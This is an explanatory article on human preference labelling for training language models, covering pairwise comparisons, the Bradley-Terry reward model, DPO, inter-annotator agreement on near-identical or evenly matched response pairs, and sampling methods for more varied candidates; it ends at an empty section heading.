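# Annotator agreement and near-identical responses in human preference labelling

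## How pairwise preference labels are collected and used

Human preference labelling is a way to gather training data for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses written by a model, then picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train the model to write more responses like the ones annotators picked. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

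Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended it to general-purpose assistants with OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

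All of this assumes that the annotator can tell which response is better, but sometimes nobody can. The two responses may say almost the same thing in almost the same way (a near-identical pair), or they may differ a good deal but be about equally good. Both are close pairs, meaning pairs that annotators cannot reliably rank.

### One prompt and three pairs

A language model picks each word partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. For example, three pairs of responses to the invented prompt "How do I keep fresh basil from going bad?" might look like this.

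| Pair | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Trim the stems and stand the bunch in a glass of water on the counter. It will keep for about a week. | Put it in the coldest part of the fridge. Basil loves the cold. |
| Near-identical | Trim the stems and stand the bunch in a glass of water on the counter. It will keep for about a week. | Cut the stems and stand the bunch in a glass of water on the counter. It should last about a week. |
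| Evenly matched | Trim the stems and stand the bunch in a glass of water on the counter. It will keep for about a week. | Blend the leaves with olive oil and freeze the paste in an ice-cube tray. It will keep for months, but only for cooking. |

Cold blackens basil leaves, so following the advice to use the fridge will ruin the bunch, and almost any annotator who knows this or looks it up will choose the response that recommends a glass of water. The responses in the near-identical pair differ almost only in that one uses "trim" and the other "cut". The responses in the evenly matched pair differ meaningfully, but which is better depends on whether the user wants leaves for a salad this week or a supply for the winter, and the prompt doesn't specify.

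### From responses to labels

Developers usually sample the responses from the model they are training or from a recent version of it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that models differ in their writing habits, so labels on output from a closely related model make training more robust. Two responses from one model also tend to resemble each other, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that similar pairs played a large role in their training for this reason.

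The annotator then sees the responses side by side. Some collectors show more than two. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, because one ranking gives a comparison for every pair in it. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give thirty-six. But the pairs in a ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into the data as separate observations, the reward model overfitted, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together during training.

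*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how its labels were collected. Annotators first rated each response on its own, then chose one of six grades from "Response 1 is much better" (recorded as -3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), and wrote down why. They could declare both responses invalid but could not choose a tie. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. The team took the three labels closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded a pair if those three labels lay more than two points apart, or if the average rounded to zero.

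Suppose three annotators grade each basil pair and such rules are applied to their labels. If they give the unequal pair -3, -3 and -2, the average rounds to -3 and the pair enters the data with the glass of water as the winner. If they give the near-identical pair -1, 1 and 1, the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. The evenly matched pair might get -2, 1 and 2. That average also rounds to zero, though the four-point spread between the labels would be enough to exclude the pair. With a single annotator, both close pairs would have stayed in the data, because every grade on the scale favours one response.

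The resulting dataset is a list of records, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Most trainers discard the grades of preference at this point and keep only which response was preferred. Lambert warns that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

To learn from these records, a trainer needs a rule that connects choices to a measure of quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

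P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Here P(A preferred) is the probability that an annotator picks response A over response B, rA and rB are the underlying scores of the two responses, which nobody observes directly, and exp is the exponential function. The quality gap is rA - rB. If the gap is 0, exp(0) equals 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If the gap is 2, exp(-2) is about 0.135 and the probability is 1/1.135, or about 88%. A gap of -2 gives about 12%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

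The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The near-identical basil pair and the evenly matched one both have a gap of about 0, so the model predicts an even split for both. But each annotator is indifferent between the near-identical responses, whereas with the evenly matched pair, half may firmly want the salad leaves and half the ice cubes. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) allows each annotator their own scoring function. Standard training merges these into one score per response, which loses the distinction between indifference and disagreement.

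The formula also underestimates annotator error when the gap is large. Its predicted error rate approaches zero as the gap grows, but people misread and misclick even on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a human answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the probability of the expected answer at 95% however large the gap.

A reward model is a model that learns the scores. Trainers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the data:

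loss = -log( 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(chosen) - r(rejected)))) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice, so the loss is small when the reward model gave that choice a high probability. At a gap of 0, the loss is 0.69 whichever response the annotator picked. At a gap of 2, it is 0.13 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring response and 2.13 if not. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as "logistic regression on reward differences".

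Each label pulls on the gap between the two scores with a strength equal to the size of the slope of the loss, which is 1 minus the probability that the reward model had assigned to the annotator's choice. The pull is 0.12 for a pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 2, and 0.5 for a close pair with a gap of 0, whichever response the annotator chose. A coin-toss label on the near-identical basil pair therefore pulls about four times as hard as a sound label on an easy pair, and the model can fit that label only through trivial differences such as "trim" versus "cut". A second annotator who chose the other response would cancel the pull, but often there is no second annotator.

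Once the reward model is trained, developers use it to train the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much.

### What direct preference optimization changes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal of high reward with a penalty for drift. For any scoring of responses, one can write down exactly which language model would meet that goal best. They turned the equation round, so that it gives the score in terms of the language model:

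s(response) = β × log( p(response) / p0(response) )

In this formula, p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the response, p0 is the probability that the reference model (a frozen copy from before training) assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The full equation has another term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

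DPO then replaces r with s in the loss above. A response scores well if training has made it more probable, and each label acts directly on the language model, raising the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one. For the basil pair, that means favouring one sentence over a nearly identical one. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes DPO as a widely used alternative to the two-stage procedure. DPO is simpler, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and on the labels.

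### Why collectors compare instead of scoring

Early teams tried the simpler method of having annotators score each response out of ten, but moved to pairwise comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when giving absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks. Annotators also use scales differently, so one person's 7 is another's 5. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both responses at once.

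The cleanest test of whether people agree more when comparing items than when rating them comes from outside language models. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same 15 experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings by pairwise comparison and by rating. Agreement among the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 is perfect), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The comparison format involved many more judgements, which could by itself have steadied the rankings, but the advantage held when the team equalised the number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found comparisons faster and more consistent for image captions, though with only eight raters.

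For text the benefit can be much smaller. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark the errors in one translation at a time and, separately, say which of two translations was better. With comparisons, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) rose only from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. The researchers had deliberately picked translation systems of similar quality. On close pairs like these, switching from single judgements to comparisons improves agreement very little.

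Collectors lose information if they gather ratings and convert them into preferences afterwards. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did this conversion for 500 human-labelled comparisons in *Peering Through Preferences*, and the result contradicted the direct comparison in 58% of cases. Their count includes pairs where the ratings were equal but the annotator named a winner, and the mismatched pairs were closer in perceived quality than the rest. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, among pairs whose two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5%. A five-point scale is too coarse to register some differences that people see when they read the texts side by side.

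### Why many pairs get only one label

Collectors usually get only one label per pair, mostly because of money. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. A budget of 30,000 labels buys 30,000 pairs with one label each or 10,000 pairs with three, and collectors tend to want the greater variety of pairs. InstructGPT had a team of about 40 contractors, but each comparison was usually labelled by only one of them because of cost. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

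OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs, though the researchers knew roughly how much accuracy this lost. On pairs with enough labels to check, the majority vote of three annotators matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, against 72% for one annotator. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. These figures measure different things, so they don't settle whether the money is better spent on more labels per pair or on more pairs.

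A second opinion adds almost nothing for the unequal basil pair, but it is the only way to find out that the other two pairs are close, because a single label looks the same whether the annotator chose at random or had a firm preference. Collectors therefore often give a sample of comparisons to more than one annotator. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five annotators, and the summarisation team drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool.

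### Why agreement matters

Those repeated labels give a measure of inter-annotator agreement, which in its simplest form is the share of cases in which two annotators pick the same response. (Better measures correct for agreement by chance.) Agreement among the InstructGPT annotators was 72.6%. Disagreement limits how accurately a reward model can predict individual labels, because even an ideal model that always predicts the majority's choice would miss every minority label. With agreement at about 73%, the ideal model would match a single annotator's label between 73% and 84% of the time. The rate would be 73% if annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, which would then be more than half the data, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair.

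Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the annotators who supplied their training labels. That is either close to the highest accuracy possible or more than ten points below it, depending on why the annotators disagreed with each other. The rate of agreement between annotators is not enough to tell which.

Agreement also matters because there may be nothing else to check. A developer can test a model's arithmetic against the right answer, but preferences are used where no right answer exists, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. The choice between the salad leaves response and the ice cubes response is one such case. Agreement is a weak substitute for a right answer because annotators can share a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence in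 a wrong answer. Annotators who had never kept basil might well agree, wrongly, that it belongs in the fridge.

Low agreement does not necessarily mean that annotators were careless. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained model, and the researchers who had written the instructions also agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on those.

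## Why annotators find some response pairs too close to judge

An annotator can fail to rank a pair for at least five reasons. The table gives an example of each, again for the prompt "How do I keep fresh basil from going bad?"

| Cause | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| The texts are nearly the same | Trim the stems and stand the bunch in a glass of water on the counter. | Cut the stems and stand the bunch in a glass of water on the counter. |
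| The texts differ but are equally good | Stand the bunch in a glass of water on the counter. It will keep for about a week. | Wrap the stems in a damp paper towel and leave the bunch in an open bag on the counter. It will keep for about a week. |
| Both responses fail | Put it in the coldest part of the fridge. | Leave it on a sunny windowsill without water. |
| Each response wins on a different criterion | Stand the bunch in a glass of water. It will keep for about a week. | Blend the leaves with oil and freeze the paste. It will keep for months, but only for cooking. |
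| One response is better, but the annotator cannot tell | Stand the bunch in a glass of water on the counter. | Put it in the coldest part of the fridge. Basil loves the cold. |

Annotators may find a pair too close to judge because the responses are nearly identical, as when one says "trim" and the other says "cut". They may also lack the knowledge to judge a pair whose responses differ in substance, for example if they don't know that cold blackens basil leaves. A collector with a high tie rate needs to distinguish these cases, because making the responses more varied won't help in the second.

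### The five causes in real data

People easily recognise identical texts when asked how similar they are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and some pairs contained the same response twice. They gave those pairs a 5 in 46 of 48 judgements and a 4 in the other two. But when asked which response is better, some people choose one even when the two items are identical.

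Equally good responses are more common when the prompt is easy. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. They argue that almost any model can handle an easy prompt, while an objective question tends to lead both models to the same answer. If so, some of these draws are between different but equally good responses and others between near-identical ones, and the votes alone don't show which.

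Chatbot Arena also has a button for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed, and found that voters pressed this button 17.1% of the time on average. In the researchers' account, each voter has a minimum standard and rejects both responses when even the better one falls short. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. These extra votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties did not change. Two responses can therefore both fail and still differ in quality, and annotators may be able to rank them if they are required to choose. Meta required its annotators to choose when it collected safety data for the model described in *Llama 2* (2023), even though both responses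 were unsafe in 35% of the pairs.

A pair can be hard to judge when each response is better on a different criterion. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it came down to personal preference. A single annotator may be torn between thoroughness and brevity, or several annotators may hold firm and opposite views, which is one source of lasting disagreement.

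In *ReFigBench*, a test of whether AI agents can rebuild diagrams from research papers as editable PowerPoint slides, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw that is easy to miss. One slide copied the blocks and labels of its source almost perfectly but pointed nearly every arrow backwards, so it depicted the reverse of the published computation. Someone who compared only the general look of the two diagrams would not notice. Zhang and colleagues also remark that errors can be hard to detect during annotation, though they don't measure how often annotators miss them. Hiring more annotators doesn't help if none of them can see the error, because they need relevant expertise or time to check.

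### The perceptual threshold

Psychologists have studied close comparisons since at least 1860, when Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics, the study of how physical differences relate to perceived ones, with experiments on sensations such as weight and brightness. Fechner and several followers believed that an observer experiences no difference between two sensations that differ by less than a certain threshold. If such a threshold applied to response pairs, an annotator comparing two responses that differed by less than it would be purely guessing.

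Others doubted that the threshold was so sharp. Peirce and Jastrow tested the idea experimentally in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885) and rejected it. Cattell's *On Errors of Observation* (1893) argues that observers make errors, which add up. An observer comparing two things makes an error in perceiving each, so the combined error is about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as large as the error for one. Errors of memory and comparison add to this. Annotators have the same difficulty with long responses, because they must remember the first while reading the second.

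Louis Thurstone turned this into a general theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which also covers qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. A specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, through what Thurstone called the discriminal process. The observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. They pick the same one nearly every time if the average impressions are far apart, but if the averages are close, the choice depends on how the impressions happen to vary.

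On this theory, judgements get gradually closer to guessing as the difference shrinks, with no abrupt change at the threshold, which researchers set by convention. A common choice is the difference that people notice half the time. If they guess the rest of the time, they will pick the right item in 75% of trials (50% from noticing and 25% from lucky guesses). In the Bradley-Terry model, whose curve is very similar to Thurstone's, 75% corresponds to a quality gap of about 1.1.

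A difference below the threshold still affects the labels. At a gap of 0.5, an annotator picks the better response 62% of the time, so one label is little better than a coin toss, but a hundred labels would usually show which response is better. The threshold applies to differences in quality rather than wording, so an annotator may see that one response uses "trim" and the other "cut" but be unable to tell which is better.

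### Expected agreement at a given quality gap

The Bradley-Terry model also predicts how often two annotators should agree. Suppose both perceive the same quality gap and judge independently. Each picks response A with probability p, so both pick A with probability p × p. Each picks B with probability 1 - p, so both pick B with probability (1 - p) × (1 - p). They agree if either happens:

expected agreement = p² + (1 - p)²

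At a gap of 1, p is 0.731. Squaring gives 0.534 for A and 0.072 for B, a total of 0.607, or 61%.

| Quality gap | Chance that one annotator picks the better response | Expected agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Agreement rises very slowly as p moves away from 0.5. If p is written as 0.5 + d, expected agreement is 0.5 + 2d², and d² is very small when d is small. When 60% of annotators would choose A, d is 0.1 and two of them agree only 52% of the time. Even at the conventional threshold, where each annotator is right 75% of the time, expected agreement is only 62.5%. Agreement of 55% therefore doesn't show that the annotators have no preference.

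All of this assumes that both annotators perceive the same gap, but often they don't. Suppose half the annotators prefer salad leaves and half prefer ice cubes, and each perceives a gap of 3 in favour of their own choice. Two annotators with the same preference agree 91% of the time and two with opposite preferences agree 9% of the time, so random pairs agree 50% of the time. The formula gives the same 50% for a gap of 0, even though each annotator here would repeat their own label 91% of the time.

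Annotators may also fail to judge independently. If two annotators both see response A first and tend to favour whatever they read first, they will agree more often than the difference in quality alone would produce. Shared mistakes, such as the belief that basil belongs in the fridge, also raise agreement. Careless slips lower it. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, agreement can't exceed about 90%, however much better one response is.

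Even when the quality gap between two responses is the same for every annotator, it isn't always enough to predict their choices. In a worked example from Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), one gap is 1.5 times as large as another, yet observers pick the better item 71% of the time in both cases, because impressions of the items in the wider pair vary more. A long, uneven response might make a more variable impression than a short one, and the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for that variability.

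A single agreement rate for a whole dataset, such as InstructGPT's, can result from very different mixtures of pairs. The rate is about 70% both when every pair has a gap of 1.5 and when half the pairs have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 3.

### Does agreement rise with the gap?

Testing the prediction requires a measure of the gap that doesn't come from the same labels. Such a measure is hard to get for language-model responses, and Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, knew of no systematic study of how well annotator disagreement tracks the gap. Their experiment tested AI judges instead of people. Teachers had already rated one set of texts for readability, and human markers had graded a set of student essays, so the researchers could calculate the gap between any two texts in a set. Six language models judged each pair twice, once in each order. On both sets, all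 six were more consistent on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps than on the quarter with the narrowest. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, chose the same text both times for 96% of the readability pairs with the widest gaps and 66% of those with the narrowest.

In *ReFigBench*, human annotators saw a diagram and two slides that AI agents had made to reproduce it. Without knowing which agent had made which slide, they chose the better one or a tie. Separately, GPT-5.4 scored every slide out of 100. Fan and colleagues then checked how often annotators had chosen the higher-scoring slide in the 2,990 judgements that weren't ties.

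| Difference between the judge's two scores | Human judgements (one run) | Agreement with one run of the judge | Agreement with the average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 90.9% |

Agreement between the judge and the human annotators rises from 46.7%, which is within sampling error of 50% for 306 judgements, to 87% as the margin grows. Averaging three runs of the judge raised agreement at every margin, so some of the apparent disagreement came from noise in the judge's scores rather than in the human choices.

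People agreed with each other on 59.1% of the overlapping judgements, which came from 154 pairs. Under the formula, a typical annotator would therefore pick the better slide about 71% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.9. But it is unclear whether a tie from one annotator and a winner from the other counts as a disagreement. Ties made up about 30% of all annotations. If these mixed cases count as disagreements, random answers with that share of ties would agree only about a third of the time, and 59.1% would be a much better result than the formula suggests. The treatment of ties also affects the researchers' observation that the judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other (72.4% against 59.1%). The two figures may not be comparable, since the judge's figure leaves out ties.

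The pattern doesn't always hold. In an experiment in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and the gap between the arguments was again based on an AI judge's assessment. People agreed with each other on 58.4% of comparisons when the gap was small, 51.5% when it was medium and 58.3% when it was large. One likely reason is that readers differ in what persuades them, so arguments the AI judge rates far apart may seem close to a particular person. An automated score helps identify close pairs only if it measures what the annotators care about.

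Comparing a strong model with a weak one seems to do little to avoid close pairs. Tang and colleagues found that the difference between two models' ratings was almost unrelated to how often voters declared a draw. Draws became slightly rarer only among the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating differences. A strong model and a weak one can still answer an easy question equally well. A mismatch does make the winner easier to predict when there is one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in win rate between the two models grew.

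### Judging the same pair twice

Two annotators may disagree because they want different things. Asking one person to judge the same pair twice removes that explanation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

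Participants repeated their original choice in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). By the agreement formula, someone with an 80% chance of picking a particular response each time would agree with themselves at that rate. Participants chose the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had originally called it "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

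The sample is too small to establish that the two grades differ. The 95% confidence intervals are about 41% to 74% for "slightly better" and about 60% to 84% for "much better". These intervals are too narrow because they treat the comparisons as independent, although all of them came from ten people. The 58.6% also isn't directly comparable with a coin toss, because participants could answer "about the same" and the study appears to count that answer on the second occasion as a failure to agree. About 18% of judgements in the main dataset were ties. Someone answering at random with that tie rate would choose the originally preferred response again only 41% of the time.

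An annotator's label can be unstable even when the responses clearly differ in content and the annotator is the actual user. Near-identical responses can't explain the inconsistency here, because the researchers generated 100 candidate pairs for each participant and used a language model to select the 15 with the most substantial differences. Nor can differences in taste between people. The remaining possibilities include responses that were about equally good and trade-offs that the same person weighed differently on another day, such as a participant who might welcome a personal touch at first and later find it intrusive.

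### Reward-model accuracy by preference strength

Researchers can also test whether weak preferences are harder to reproduce by measuring how well a reward model predicts them. The largest published breakdown of this kind, now old, comes from Llama 2. Its annotators chose the better of two responses and then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and measured how often each predicted the annotator's choice on pairs held back from training.

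| Stated preference strength | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Both models' accuracy was close to chance on the pairs that annotators could barely separate. Meta had trained the models to give larger score differences where annotators graded their preferences as stronger, but this did not create the pattern. The accuracy of a version of the helpfulness model trained without the grades still fell from 79.1% to 54.5% over the same four levels.

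For Llama 2's reward models, as for InstructGPT's, accuracy alone can't show whether the model is weak or the labels are noisy. *Llama 2* attributes the difficulty of predicting preferences between similar responses to annotators' subjectivity and their reliance on subtle details. It also reports that annotators agreed more often on distinct responses than on similar ones.

Meta collected its preference labels in 14 weekly batches and kept replacing the model that wrote the responses with a better one. Over those batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. The team attributed this to annotators increasingly having to choose between two equally good responses.

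## Choosing response pairs that differ enough to compare

Collectors can avoid many close pairs before annotation by changing how they generate and pair responses. Sampling two responses from the same model is the simplest method, but it produces many pairs that differ only in wording. Making the responses as different as possible also has a drawback, because the model may learn little from a pair that is very easy to judge.

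### Why responses to the same prompt are so alike

A setting called temperature partly determines how much a model's responses vary. At temperature T, the model raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model begins its basil answer with "Trim" 90% of the time and "Cut" 10% of the time. Two responses will begin with different words 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 98.8% and 1.2%, and the openings differ only 2.4% of the time. At temperature 2 they become 75% and 25%, and the openings differ 37.5% of the time. A low temperature therefore produces more near-identical pairs, but a high one may only vary the words, as it does here, where the user gets the same advice whether the response begins with "Trim" or "Cut".

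In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves. They had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot users, 50 times per prompt, at temperature 1. They compared responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. The average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. When the researchers raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p sampling, which rules out words much less probable than the most probable one, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

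Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the developers may have trained their models on overlapping or AI-generated data, but the companies disclose too little to check this.

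As a baseline for these similarity scores, Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2, the figure for responses to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format. They looked at pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the team identified different ideas. The repetition is real, since 61% is well above 32%, but much of the raw score comes from answering the same prompt.

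Some prompts also have one obvious answer, even when many would be acceptable. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Two randomly chosen responses would both make that comparison about 65% of the time. People's answers might be just as repetitive, but neither team had a reliable set of human answers for comparison.

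Sampling twice from one model may be becoming a worse way to get responses that differ. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21, although their embeddings moved closer together.

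### What ordinary sets of responses leave out

If every response takes the same view, annotators cannot show that they prefer a different one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the responses are secular, both groups might choose the warmest, and their labels would look the same.

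To find out how often this happens, the team first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. Three came from a set that the researchers had selected by hand to contrast on some value, with one at each extreme and one in between. The fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3.

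The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, tolerance, participation). Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension, and a participant's position on each dimension was their average score. Positions varied widely within every country but hardly at all between countries.

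The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each at temperature 1, and used GPT-4o to judge where each response fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions.

The 41% figure excludes choices of the ordinary Llama response, which participants picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The team excluded these choices because the Llama response usually duplicated one of the extremes. The figure therefore shows how people chose among deliberately contrasting responses, and doesn't mean that the other 59% dislike ordinary chatbot answers.

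Sampling more responses is an inefficient way to get responses that differ enough to compare. On average across the models, a set of four independent samples contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. If each response has the same chance q of being traditional, the chance of at least one in four is 1 - (1 - q)⁴. Setting this to 15% gives q ≈ 4%. A collector would then need 23 samples to have a 60% chance of getting one traditional response, and more if some prompts almost never produce one. Changing the temperature didn't reliably help.

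### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead made the responses in a set depend on each other, so that including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It needs only one model and a change to the instructions:

1. Give the model the user's prompt with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."
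2. Have it write all four in one output, with a marker at the start of each. The model can see the first response while it writes the second, so it can take a different approach. Independent samples can't do this.
3. Split the output at the markers. For their final dataset, the team also told the model to make each response self-contained and to avoid openings such as "As a X", which would give away the exercise.
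4. Show the responses to the annotator as separate candidates.

For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent samples from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked nearly the same question. In the negatively correlated set, one response welcomed the break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested working on it for just five minutes.

With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, although neither dimension appears in the instruction.

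The team then tested whether training could pick up the preferences. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset with many conversations about values, and prepared three versions with different candidate responses. GPT-4o chose the response in each set that best matched a target value. The researchers trained models on these choices and had the same judge compare each trained model's answers with the original's. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect. These are the results for the smaller of two Llama models after supervised fine-tuning (training on the chosen responses) and DPO:

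| Target value | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The negatively correlated set gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of the four values, four training methods and two model sizes. Using 21 models helped with traditional and survival values, but far less than asking one model for varied answers.

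GPT-4o applied each value consistently in the experiment, but real annotators would be noisier. The researchers also looked for only two kinds of variety, so they describe their evidence that the method works more generally as comparatively weak. They did use the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators.

More varied responses won't necessarily increase inter-annotator agreement. Negatively correlated sampling would replace many near-identical basil pairs with choices such as salad leaves or ice cubes, on which people may firmly disagree. These choices are useful for learning how preferences differ. To train one reward model for everyone, someone collecting labels may instead want responses that differ in accuracy or clarity, and would have to change the instruction to ask for them. The study did not test such instructions.

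### Using other models or other instructions

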